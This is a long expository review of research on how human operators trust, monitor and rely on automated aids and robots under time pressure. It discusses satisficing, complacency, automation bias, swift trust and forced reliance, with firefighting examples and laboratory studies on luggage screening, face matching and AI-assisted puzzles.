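A made-up example shows how this produces delay. Suppose an operator using a robot has trust of 0.9 and self-confidence of 0.7. The robot's capability suddenly drops to 0.3, and she sees this immediately. With s at 0.5 and no random variation, her trust falls to 0.6, then 0.45, then 0.375, and her preference falls from 0.2 to −0.1, −0.25 and −0.325. Gao and Lee set the threshold at 0.27, so she doesn't take over until the third step, although she prefers manual control from the first.

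Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. Faults affected the automatic control in some trials and the manual control in others. Participants tended to stay in one mode for a whole trial. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in reliance, depending on the condition. Without the threshold, the simulated operators kept switching modes within a trial, and the fit fell to 6 per cent in the condition Gao and Lee used as an illustration.

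These results are a weaker test of the model than they look, because Gao and Lee chose some of its settings by searching for values that fitted the same data. They recommend testing it on other tasks. An earlier thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, gives some independent support for the model's main components. It found that trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in people's use of three automatic controllers.

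In decision field theory, the threshold rises with the time available, so a deadline should lower it. If it fell to 0.13 in the example, the operator would take over at the second step instead of the third. She would also react to smaller and briefer differences, so she would switch more often, sometimes for no good reason. The model predicts that people in a hurry will act sooner on whichever preference they have, including a preference for manual control, not that they will generally rely more on automation.

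A deadline should also give first impressions more influence. With s at 0.5, an operator's initial trust makes up half of her trust after one step, but only about 6 per cent after four. If she has to choose after one step, her initial bias may determine her choice. But Gao and Lee did not vary the time limit and used a constant in its place, so their data don't test any of these predictions.

The model leaves out the choice to check. In it, the operator gets information without effort whenever the automation is observable, so she never has to decide whether to look for more. It predicts reliance from trust and self-confidence, but not when she will stop checking. *Modeling the interplay between human trust and monitoring* (2022) deals with checking more directly. It uses people's behaviour in a web-based experiment, where they supervised a robot worker, to model how likely a supervisor is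 to monitor the robot at a given level of trust.

### How often to look

An operator needs to test a robot only once if its reliability never changes, but must keep checking automation that may fail at any moment and decide how long to wait between checks. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that showing an operator checks too little requires first specifying the best possible rate of checking. Bagheri and Jamieson take up this argument in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* and add, following Moray, that even an operator who divides attention optimally can miss a failure. Judging an operator's checking therefore requires measuring how often the operator looked.

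Bagheri and Jamieson calculated such a benchmark for a flight simulation with three equally important tasks. Operators had to watch engine gauges for faults that the automation failed to correct, keep the aircraft on target with a joystick, and keep the fuel in two tanks within limits. The calculation assumed that they could look at only one task at a time, for one second per look. In pilot trials, people looked at a single task at a fixed rate set by a metronome, while the researchers recorded how much they missed. From these results, the researchers worked out that the division of looks with the lowest total penalty for what was missed was one look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, at the aircraft's position every 1.5 seconds and at the fuel every 8.5 seconds.

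Surprisingly, the automation's reliability made almost no difference to the share of looks that should go to the gauges. That share was 23.2 per cent when the automation corrected 87.5 per cent of faults, and 22.8 per cent when it corrected only 56.25 per cent.

This follows because Bagheri and Jamieson scored operators on the proportion of failures they missed, so missing both failures in a ten-minute block with the reliable automation counted as much as missing all seven with the unreliable one. The failures came at random and operators had ten seconds to catch each one, so catching a given proportion required looking equally often in both cases. If each missed failure did the same amount of harm, like each wrong decision in the example of the two robots, looking at the more reliable automation would prevent less than a third as much harm as looking at the less reliable one. The operator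 should then spend more time on the other tasks.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied the benchmark to eye-tracking data from 24 people. Those whose automation was always highly reliable looked at the gauges less often than the other participants and detected fewer failures. By the eighth of twelve blocks, they were looking about as often as the others, but their detection rate was still lower. A count of missed failures alone would therefore not have shown that their checking had improved. Nobody told the participants when they had missed a failure, so they had little help in improving.

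The effect of a deadline on optimal monitoring depends on which task has the deadline. If operators had five seconds to catch a failure instead of ten, they would need to look at the gauges more often to catch the same proportion. If the deadline is on another task, they may do best to look at the gauges less and accept more misses. For example, if urgent work leaves an operator time to look at the gauges only once every 20 seconds, about half of all ten-second failures will begin and end between looks, even if she divides her attention as well as possible.

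## How satisficing differs from complacency, swift trust and forced reliance

A record of every time an operator looked at the automation can show how often she checked it, but not why she stopped. She may have seen enough to satisfy her, been too busy to think of checking, trusted the people who supplied the machine, or had nothing else to rely on. The best way to prevent missed failures depends on the reason. For example, a busy operator needs fewer tasks, while one with nothing else to rely on needs a second instrument.

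### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring automation too little. An operator with no good reason to check it, like the one who was right only 70 per cent of the time on his own, isn't complacent for not checking.

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A firefighter who is dragging a hose and listening to two radio channels may not think about the robot's gas sensor at all, so she never decides that it is good enough.

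Automation bias is using an automated aid in place of seeking or weighing other information. Suppose a gauge beside the workshop door shows that a gas pipe is losing pressure. A firefighter shows automation bias if they would normally read the gauge but skip it because the robot has reported the room clear. Researchers had usually studied automation bias and complacency separately, but the 2010 review offers a single attention-based model of both.

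Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish complacency from automation bias by how the automation fails. They examined the first failure after the automation had worked correctly many times. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. The firefighter's robot could report a gas-filled room as clear, or its sensor could fail and send nothing, which a crew used to hearing only alarms might take to mean that the room was safe.

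However, neither error would show that someone is satisficing. A firefighter who tested the robot in five rooms, was satisfied and stopped testing could make both.

### Swift trust

Film crews are the favourite example in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996). Crew members may be strangers. They have a difficult job to finish by a deadline and don't expect to work together again. On the usual account, trust grows slowly, as people take small risks with one another and nothing bad happens. A temporary crew has no time for this, yet its members behave as if they already trusted one another.

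Swift trust arises largely because people trust roles. *Swift trust* (Thompson, 2014), a review for Canada's defence research agency, describes the theory that members assume anyone given a place in the team acquired the necessary skills elsewhere, and that these skills "do not need to be verified or negotiated". A camera operator, for example, trusts an electrician he has never met mainly because he trusts the system that trains electricians and keeps bad ones off film sets.

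Meyerson and colleagues list conditions that help swift trust form, including clear goals, distinct roles and a respected leader who chose the members personally. People who trust the leader's judgement can extend that trust to whomever the leader picked. The members also need to depend on each other moderately. If they hardly do, they don't need trust, and if both dependence and risk are very high, there is "too little data for too high stakes".

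Thompson finds that the theory doesn't specify which conditions are essential or how long a team can last and still count as temporary. Some of the film examples also fit it badly, since a director who hires the same experts for every film isn't working with strangers. Roles can also create distrust as quickly as trust. In Canadian teams in Afghanistan, some military staff were surprised by how young their civilian colleagues were and inferred that they lacked expertise. The civilians felt they had to prove themselves before anyone would listen.

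Swift trust can also affect how people check afterwards. Meyerson and colleagues argue that people short of time look for evidence that confirms their first impression. They may overlook small lapses because they are too busy to dwell on them, although a serious breach can destroy the trust and make it hard to rebuild. Möllering notes in *The Leap of Faith* that members of swift-trust groups tend not to commit themselves much at first and are more cautious than their ready cooperation suggests.

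Haring, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Applying the swift trust model to human-robot teaming*, extended the theory to robots. Their version has four components:

- **Imported information** is what a person already knows or believes on joining the team, such as a stereotype or the fact that the robot has a certificate.
- **Surface-level cues** are what the person can see of the robot.
- **Individual trust tendencies** are differences in how readily people trust.
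- **Environmental factors** are features of the setting in which the team works.

In *Advancing Human-Robot Teams*, Patel, Napoli and colleagues (2022) focus on surface-level cues and imported information, which in their framework combine to produce low, medium or high swift trust. Webb and Hunt add that the relevant information may concern the robot's provider. For example, a firefighter who has never seen a particular robot model may have years of experience with the fire service that issued it.

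The theory needs some adjustment to fit a robot. Möllering points out that the members of a human team have reasons to behave well, because others will judge them by the project's success and they may need their reputations for the next job. A robot has no such reasons, so the firefighter's trust has to rest on the people who built, tested and issued it, who do have reputations to lose. A certificate is reasonable grounds for that trust if it is based on a good test. The robot's appearance is a much weaker ground, since a sturdy chassis is no evidence that the gas sensor works.

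Some evidence suggests that people trust machines before they have any experience of them. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people new to an automated aid tended to consider it trustworthy, and misused it when it was worse than their own judgement. Their initial trust was high, but it could equally have come from a general belief that machines are accurate as from a role or a reputation. Milivojevic and colleagues, who ran the experiment with two robots, expected swift trust in a newly formed team to be fragile once things went wrong.

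### Where trust comes from and when assessment ends

Swift trust is defined by its source. *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* contrasts swift trust, which people have before they interact, with knowledge-based trust, which they build by interacting, and argues that the two form through fundamentally different processes. The stopping rule defines only when assessment ends, so a satisficer can reach her trust threshold by either route or a mixture of them.

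The two kinds of gas-sensing robot, one right in 95 per cent of rooms and the other in 75, show how a mixture might work. An operator who is right 90 per cent of the time on her own should rely on a robot only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of being the better kind, because its expected accuracy then at least matches hers (0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 75 = 90). With no other information, she needed five correct reports to reach that threshold. Suppose the fire service certifies its robots with a test that passes all the better ones and half of the worse ones. The chance that a certified robot is the better kind is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 67 per cent. Two correct reports raise this to 76 per cent, so she can stop checking three reports sooner.

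If the test passed only a quarter of the worse robots, the chance would be 80 per cent before she had seen any reports. She could then rely on the robot without checking it herself. In that case she shows swift trust, because her trust comes from the certificate, and she also satisfices, because she stops when her trust reaches her threshold. (People who trust swiftly don't usually do this arithmetic. It only shows that the two descriptions can apply to one person at the same moment.)

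One can also occur without the other. A firefighter may trust the certificate and still test the robot in every room because her service requires it, or she may trust it without having any threshold in mind. Möllering's account of trust helps to describe the second case. He argues that reasons, routines and experience can support trust but never remove all uncertainty, so a person who trusts must "suspend" the remaining doubt and act as if it had been resolved in her favour. A satisficer also leaves some doubt unresolved, but her standard limits how much she will accept, whereas someone who merely suspends her doubt may never have considered how much there is.

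### Forced reliance

Abbass and colleagues, describing the sociologist Barber's account of trust, use "forced reliance" for the position of someone who can't judge someone else's competence and so must count on that person to meet a moral obligation. Most patients are in this position with a surgeon, but a patient may trust the surgeon completely and may be free to choose a different one. For automation under time pressure, the phrase means more narrowly that a person depends on the automation because she has no acceptable alternative, whatever she thinks of it.

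This kind of reliance is weak evidence of trust. Abbass and colleagues repeat Mayer and colleagues' condition that a decision counts as trusting only if the person makes it freely. They also include a table, derived from Dzindolet's work, that relates trust to reliance. In it, people who trust automation rely on it, rightly or wrongly, and people who distrust it either disuse it or rightly rely on themselves. The table doesn't cover a firefighter who distrusts the robot but follows its report anyway.

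A firefighter relies on a robot's report only if a different report could have changed what she did. She isn't relying on it if she hears someone shouting and would go in regardless of what the robot reported.

### Four firefighters at the door

Suppose four firefighters stand at the door of the burning workshop, each on a different day. Each has a robot's "clear" report and a minute to decide, and each goes in without sampling the air herself.

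A firefighter who satisfices asks the robot for a second gas reading and asks its operator when the sensor was last tested, then stops checking because both answers satisfy her. A complacent firefighter is busy with her hose and radio and never thinks of checking, although she had time and it was worth doing. A firefighter showing swift trust has seen the fire service's certificate on the robot and assumes that someone competent has tested it. A firefighter forced to rely on the robot thinks its sensor is poor, but her own meter is broken, someone is trapped inside, and she has no other way to detect gas.

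An observer who saw only four people walk through a door could not tell them apart, but changing the circumstances would help. The table shows what each definition predicts the firefighter would do if she had ten minutes, if she could test the sensor in two seconds with a canister of known gas, or if an open flame nearby made an explosion more likely. These predictions are not experimental results.

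| | Ten minutes to decide | A two-second test | A greater risk of explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Still stops after two good answers, unless haste had lowered her standard | Uses it in place of a slower check, then stops | Raises her standard and checks more |
| Complacency | Still doesn't check, unless her other tasks ease off | Doesn't use it unless something prompts her | Goes in as before, unless the flame makes her think of the sensor |
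| Swift trust | Probably still doesn't check | Probably doesn't use it, because she thinks someone has already tested the robot | Starts checking if the stakes are too high for a certificate to settle |
| Forced reliance | Sends for a working meter | Uses it only if a bad result would keep her outside | Goes in or stays out, depending on the danger to the person inside |

With extra time, only the firefighter who was forced to rely on the robot would clearly behave differently, because she could use it to find an alternative. Cutting the minute to ten seconds would instead affect the satisficer, the only one who was using the time to check. She would have to drop a check, accept a lower standard or stay outside, while the others could carry on as before.

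Raising the stakes is harder to interpret, because it may lead both the satisficer and the firefighter with swift trust to check more. An experimenter could tell them apart by revealing that the certificate had expired. This should matter a great deal to the firefighter with swift trust, who relied on the certificate, and little to the satisficer, who was satisfied by her own two checks. Having someone else take over the complacent firefighter's radio might be enough to make her think of the sensor.

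People will often have more than one reason for not checking. A firefighter might trust the certificate, be too busy to question it and have a broken meter. If removing one of these reasons didn't change her behaviour, that would prove little, because either of the others could be enough to keep her from checking.

### Is satisficing a kinder name for complacency?

A sceptic could say that neither the satisficing firefighter nor the complacent one found out whether the room was safe, and that an explosion would kill either of them. After an accident, anyone can claim to have seen enough. That claim is hard to refute if nobody knew the standard beforehand, and a standard that required no checks would excuse any neglect.

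Satisficing does not excuse complacency, and a person can be guilty of complacency while satisficing. Satisficing describes how she stops checking, whereas complacency is a judgement that she checked too little. The operator who is right 90 per cent of the time on her own needs five correct reports before she accepts a robot, so if she accepts it after three, she is satisficing but also complacent. An operator can also become complacent later, if she tests the robot in dry rooms in the morning and still relies on that result when the building has filled with steam.

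But it doesn't follow that the two words mean the same thing. A satisficer stops checking after good answers and continues after bad ones. If a firefighter is complacent because other tasks have taken her attention, how much she checks should depend mainly on how busy she is. An experiment could randomly make the results of checks good or bad, and separately give some participants more to do. The experimenter would need to record every check. Trust questionnaires wouldn't be enough, because the first three of the four firefighters might all report high trust.

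Asking participants in advance what would satisfy them would help, though the question might prompt them to check. The experimenter could ask only half of them and see whether the other half behaved differently. Showing that their standards were too low would also require a benchmark like the one Bagheri and Jamieson calculated.

Checking that responds to results doesn't prove satisficing, because someone who carefully weighed whether each check was worth making would respond to them too. However, she would test the robot less if she learned that her own judgement was too poor to be a serious alternative, whereas a satisficer with a fixed standard would go on testing until the robot met it. The strongest evidence for the sceptic would be a firefighter who asks for a second reading, hears that it contradicts the first, and goes in anyway with time to spare and her own meter working, because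 she would have had no standard that the answers could fail.

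## Laboratory experiments on time pressure and reliance

Giving a firefighter ten minutes instead of one could help to reveal why she isn't checking the robot. Psychologists have varied the time available in many experiments, using luggage X-rays, photographs of faces and logic puzzles. Typically, an automated aid gives advice on each case and a person makes the final decision. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured how often people agreed with the aid, which is evidence of reliance. In a few, they recorded how much people examined the material themselves, which is closer to checking, and in a few they asked about trust.

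### When haste improves performance

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. The extra dependence improved joint performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

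A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a person working alone is right in 80 of 100 cases while her aid is right in 95. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in 23 cases, and the aid will be right in 19 of those. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, joint accuracy will be 87.5 per cent. If time pressure makes her follow the aid every time, it will rise to 95 per cent. With an aid that is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same change would lower joint accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent.

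*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarises a related experiment by Rice and Keller, in which people under time pressure did as well as a highly reliable aid or better. Those who did better must have corrected some of the aid's errors, since always following it would only have matched its performance. People with enough time tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. The 2013 study then varied how hard the targets were to find, and concluded that time pressure helps less when they are easy. This makes sense, since people find most easy targets without help and gain little by deferring to the aid.

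Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might be used to stop people from underusing reliable automation. This would be an odd remedy for a fire service, which would first have to know that its robots were reliable in the conditions at hand. If it knew that, it could tell its crews to follow them.

The extra dependence may also have been forced reliance, if hurried people had no time to form an opinion of their own.

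### Looking at less of the bag

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, came closer to measuring how much people check. Their 45 participants, all novices, looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Some had 5 seconds per bag and the others had 10. The computer showed the whole image for a fifth of a second and then greyed it out. To see more, participants had to move a small window over the image with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of it each person uncovered before deciding. For half of the 240 bags, an aid first showed green for safe or red for a threat. It was right 85 per cent of the time, and nearly all its errors were false alarms.

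Participants correctly judged 90.4 per cent of the bags when they had 10 seconds and 83.7 per cent when they had 5. The deadline accounted for about 17 per cent of the variance in accuracy. Participants uncovered 14.7 per cent of the image per second with the 5-second limit and 11.3 per cent with the 10-second limit, but with less time they still gave up sooner on bags with no weapon in them. With 10 seconds, they uncovered 22.7 percentage points more of a harmless bag than of one with a weapon, where they could stop as soon as they found it. With 5 seconds, the difference was 16.8 points. The aid also reduced this difference, but by less, from 22.0 points to 18.0.

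In this task, people uncover the image both to do the job and to check the aid. Hurried people who uncover less may therefore just be doing the job less thoroughly, as they would without an aid. A better test is whether the aid shortens the search more when time is short, as it should if haste lowers people's standard for accepting the aid's output. Rieger and colleagues found no such interaction between the aid and time pressure, in the area uncovered or in any other measure. Their experiment had 45 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that people in a hurry become satisfied with automation sooner.

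Rieger and colleagues explain the low reliance on the aid by noting that participants were right more often without it (88.3 per cent) than with it (86.3 per cent), so it was sensible not to depend on it much. This explanation fits the participants who had 10 seconds better than those who had 5. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells dangerous bags from harmless ones, regardless of how readily they raise the alarm. The aid alone scored 2.59. Participants with 10 seconds averaged 2.81, so they could reasonably ignore it, but those with 5 seconds averaged 1.96 and would have done better to follow it every time.

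Participants also rated their trust in the aid, but only once, after the half of the experiment in which they used it. A single rating can't show whether trust explains when someone stopped searching a particular bag.

Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found different results with a better aid. They used a similar mouse-over method in two experiments in which people searched for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure lowered the sensitivity of people working alone but not of those with a highly reliable aid. Both time pressure and the aid made people search less. Rieger and Manzey take this to mean that participants followed the aid's recommendations without thoroughly checking them.

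Yet at every level of time pressure, human and aid together were less sensitive than the aid alone. Participants would have matched the aid by always following it, so they must have sometimes overruled it and done worse as a result. They seem to have checked too little to correct the aid reliably, but followed it too rarely to get its full benefit.

### Explanations on a deadline

One possible remedy is to make automation more transparent by showing people what it is doing or why. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. They also caught fewer of its errors, according to a summary by Salatino, Prével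 and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*.

Greater transparency made people's use of the aid more accurate, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline. In an invented example, transparency might raise accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent when people have 25 seconds, and from 75 to 80 per cent when they have 12. Transparency would help at both deadlines, but accuracy would still be ten points lower with the shorter one.

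In this experiment, transparency also raised participants' ratings of trust and made them better at deciding when to accept the advice. Higher ratings alone wouldn't show that their trust was better calibrated, because an explanation can make bad advice sound convincing too.

When a person has only 12 seconds to decide, reading an explanation leaves less time for the decision. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, speculate that as tasks become more demanding, the harm from dividing attention may cancel out the benefit of an explanation. A firefighter with a minute to decide might therefore find a short statement such as "sensor unreliable in steam" more useful than a full account of how the robot reached its conclusion.

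### Advice before or after one's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared giving people an AI's advice at the outset with giving it after they had committed to an answer. Participants solved logic puzzles about sick aliens, using a set of rules to find a medicine that suited each alien's symptoms. The best medicine earned 1 point, a second one that worked but addressed fewer symptoms earned half a point, and the rest earned nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60 per cent of puzzles, the second-best in 20 per cent and a wrong one in 20 per cent, for an average score of 0.70, and gave a brief reason for each choice. To create time pressure, the researchers displayed a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, although participants could keep working after it reached zero.

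In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some under time pressure and others without it. Swaroop and colleagues counted an answer as overreliance if it matched the AI's answer and was wrong or second-best. Among people who saw the AI's advice first, time pressure raised overreliance from 41 per cent to 59 per cent of the puzzles on which the AI's answer was wrong or second-best. Among those who had to answer before seeing the advice, it raised overreliance from 36 per cent to 44 per cent. Average scores fell only slightly under time pressure, from 0.77 to 0.74 with advice first and from 0.79 to 0.76 with advice second. The average score of people with no AI fell much further, from 0.66 to 0.51.

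The hurried participants may have used their time well, even though they overrelied on the advice. When advice came first, time pressure cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41. At those rates, a person would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without time pressure and 29 with it, scoring roughly 12 and 22 points. Treating almost twice as many aliens more than made up for following some bad advice, but it would not if a wrong medicine killed the patient.

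The second-best medicine is also a good test of satisficing in Simon's sense. A participant can work through the rules, confirm that the recommended medicine is effective and accept it because it meets her standard, without finding out whether a better one exists. Someone who accepts a wrong medicine has probably either not checked it or made a mistake in checking. The overreliance figures combine puzzles with second-best and wrong recommendations, so they can't be used to work out how much of the rise from 41 to 59 per cent was due to satisficing.

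The first experiment gave less clear results. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the clock, and the clock did not significantly increase overreliance on advice that came first (51 per cent without it and 56 per cent with it). People who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If professionals do the same, they may keep working quickly after a busy period ends, even when they have time to check.

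Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, gave participants one period to study a case and answer it, and a second to see the AI's suggestion and make a final decision. Participants tended to follow the suggestion less often when the second period was shorter. The effect of the first period's length depended on the task.

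In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer, with no time limit on either answer. The researchers had told them the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Participants switched between "same" and "different" on 17.7 per cent of pairs after seeing the faces for 2 seconds, and on 14.8 per cent after 10 seconds. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

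Even that may not mean people are more willing to defer. Hua and colleagues point out that people who see the faces only briefly make more mistakes, so an accurate system's advice differs from their answers more often and they have more chances to switch.

Participants also could not check the system's verdict, because the faces had disappeared by the time it appeared. They had to rely on their memory and their confidence. When the system was right, they changed 30 per cent of the answers they had called guesses, but only 6.7 per cent of those they had called definite. The figures were almost the same when it was wrong, at 33 and 6.7 per cent. This fits the role that Gao and Lee's model gives to self-confidence.

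The timing of advice has also mattered in luggage screening. Salatino and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag and agreed with many of an aid's incorrect verdicts. In one experiment, the aid gave its verdict before people inspected the bag, and the shorter deadline lowered performance with or without the aid. In the other, the verdict came after the inspection, and the shorter deadline lowered performance only for people without the aid. The shorter deadline did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

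### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the aids differed in how good they were relative to the people using them. The table compares three of the experiments, with the alien scores given as percentages of the maximum.

| | Luggage | Alien medicines | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Rieger and colleagues | Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Hua and colleagues |
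| Aid alone | 85% | 70% | 92.3% |
| People alone | 88.3% | 66% without the clock, 51% with it | 65.3% |
| People with the aid | 86.3% | 77% without the clock, 74% with it (advice first) | 79.8% after 10 seconds, 77.6% after 2 |
| Effect of haste on reliance | No increase found | More agreement with wrong or second-best advice | More switching |

Time pressure increased reliance in the two tasks where the aid was better than people working alone. It had no detectable effect on reliance in luggage screening, where the aid was slightly worse. Three experiments can't establish a rule, especially when they differ in many other ways, but the drone experiments also suggest that people gain most from deferring when the aid is good and the targets are hard to find. Similarly, Hua and colleagues saw the same pattern in an earlier experiment with easier faces, but it was not statistically significant.

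The severity of the deadline may matter too. Rieger and colleagues note that the experiments by Rice and his co-workers used much stronger time pressure, which might have forced people to depend on the aid. Five seconds is enough to search part of a bag, but with much less time, a person may have formed no judgment of her own to compare with the aid's.

The effect of the order of advice is harder to interpret because a deadline can act in two ways. If it leaves less time to examine the case, people make more mistakes and are less confident in their own answers, so they have more reason to defer to the aid. If it leaves less time to reconsider, they tend to keep the answer they already have, as Gao and Lee's model would suggest, and when advice comes first, that answer may well be the aid's. Swaroop and colleagues compare this to anchoring, in which people start from the first information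 they receive and, if rushed, stop adjusting too soon.

Joint performance follows a more regular pattern, typically falling between that of the human alone and that of the automation alone, according to Patton and colleagues. The luggage and face results both fit this pattern. The gap was large in the face task, where people scored about 13 to 15 points below a system whose accuracy they knew. Based on the counts Hua and colleagues report, participants appear to have kept their own answer in roughly half of the cases where it was wrong and the system's was right.

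On the alien puzzles, people working with the AI did better on average than either people or the AI alone. Most of this gain came from the half of participants who overrelied least. Under time pressure, the other half did not significantly outperform the AI alone. People likely gained from the AI here because they could check a puzzle answer by working through the rules, whereas they couldn't check a verdict on faces they could no longer see.

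Making people answer before they see advice may help those who overrely on it most. Among the hurried participants who received a mixture of assistance, the heavier overreliers scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70 per cent when it came after their own answer. The others did about as well either way and were faster with the advice first. This analysis was exploratory, but Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who overrelied in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. A system could therefore use people's early decisions to identify whom to slow down.

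### Pathologists, cadets and people with money to lose

Some experiments have used tasks closer to professional work. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with an AI's help. The study measured reliance on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement). Average reliance was 0.49 over 280 estimates without time pressure and 0.55 over 280 with it. Average confidence was almost the same, at 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it. These are descriptive averages, and the reliance scale measures agreement with the AI, not trust in it.

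Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions and increased the time pressure towards the end. Participants then called on the automation more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. This increased reliance may mean only that they had more to do.

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers from Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Participants played drone operators who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. Some cases had an obvious answer, and others required weighing a military advantage against harm to civilians or infrastructure. The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely on the AI too much and so change their decisions, but they report no effect of time pressure on how often participants attacked.

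Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had less time and when they had the AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4, and from 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues say that the effect of time pressure supports the hypothesis that haste may lead to overreliance. That goes too far, because a cadet can feel less responsible for a rushed decision even if he made it entirely on his own, and they don't report how often participants agreed with the AI, either overall or when it was wrong.

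*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) compares time pressure with the threat of losing money. Time pressure appeared to make people rely more on an AI's advice, and it reduced their accuracy. They became worse at adopting the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and at keeping their own answer when only they were right. People who trusted the AI more also tended to be worse at judging when to rely on it.

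The threat of losing money made people spend 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the advice. This slowdown is consistent with satisficers raising their standard because the stakes were higher, although most of the extra effort went into people's own answers rather than into assessing the AI. Despite the extra time, the threat reduced both accuracy and appropriate reliance.

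### Does less checking mean a lower standard?

Rieger and Manzey's visual-search experiments show that people looked less, but not whether they stopped because they trusted the aid enough. The stopping rule is a natural explanation for the shorter searches, since a person in a hurry might lower her trust threshold and accept the aid after a brief look. The search could also be short because time ran out, or because the effort of working quickly left no attention for questioning the aid, as in complacency.

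Cao and colleagues found that people with little time for a final decision tended to keep their own first answer. If they were satisficing, they settled for their own judgement rather than the automation's. A deadline may make people settle sooner in general without making them more easily satisfied with automation.

Patton and colleagues studied how much evidence people gather before deciding, though they did not vary time pressure. In their naval task, 126 participants steered a ship among six others and tried to identify the one that was hunting or shadowing them. Each move produced more evidence, but it was never conclusive because about a quarter of the other ships' moves were random. Participants could end a trial whenever they felt sure, so the number of moves indicated how much evidence they required. In earlier studies, people without help were right only about half the time. An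 automated aid that highlighted the most likely ship made participants faster and more accurate, though still less accurate than they could have been. Explaining the aid's choice made little difference.

Adding a deadline to this task would directly test the stopping rule. Suppose a participant with plenty of time accepts the highlighted ship after four suspicious moves. If time pressure lowers her standard, she might accept it after two, but she should still keep looking if the ship sails in the wrong direction. A complacent participant would also stop early, but regardless of where the ship went.

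## Evidence from emergency response

Most participants in these experiments were novices, and a wrong answer had little consequence for them, whereas emergency workers face real danger and often have decades of experience. Researchers have studied these workers directly and have also put volunteers through staged or simulated emergencies. These studies come closer to the situation of the firefighter at the door, but none of those described here recorded when a person stopped assessing a machine.

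### Fire commanders and the first workable action

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' service. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over it to find points where the officer could have acted differently. They found 156 decision points in 32 incidents. The officers estimated that 132 of the decisions took less than a minute.

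Officers almost never described the hard choices between options that Klein and colleagues had expected. In 127 of the 156 cases, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation, or occasionally a likeness to a particular past event, and did what such situations usually call for. One commander saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and had the crowd moved back. In 11 cases, the officer had to invent a response to something unfamiliar. Officers compared options in only 18 cases, and only on a few considerations, such as time and risk. The researchers based their recognition-primed decision model on these findings. Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a later summary, gives the model's most important claim, which is that experience lets people generate a plausible option first.

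This is close to satisficing in Simon's sense, but the officers were choosing actions, such as where to aim the water or when to pull a crew out. They had no automated teammate, and the interviews did not measure trust. The study therefore can't show that a commander would accept a robot's report once it seemed good enough.

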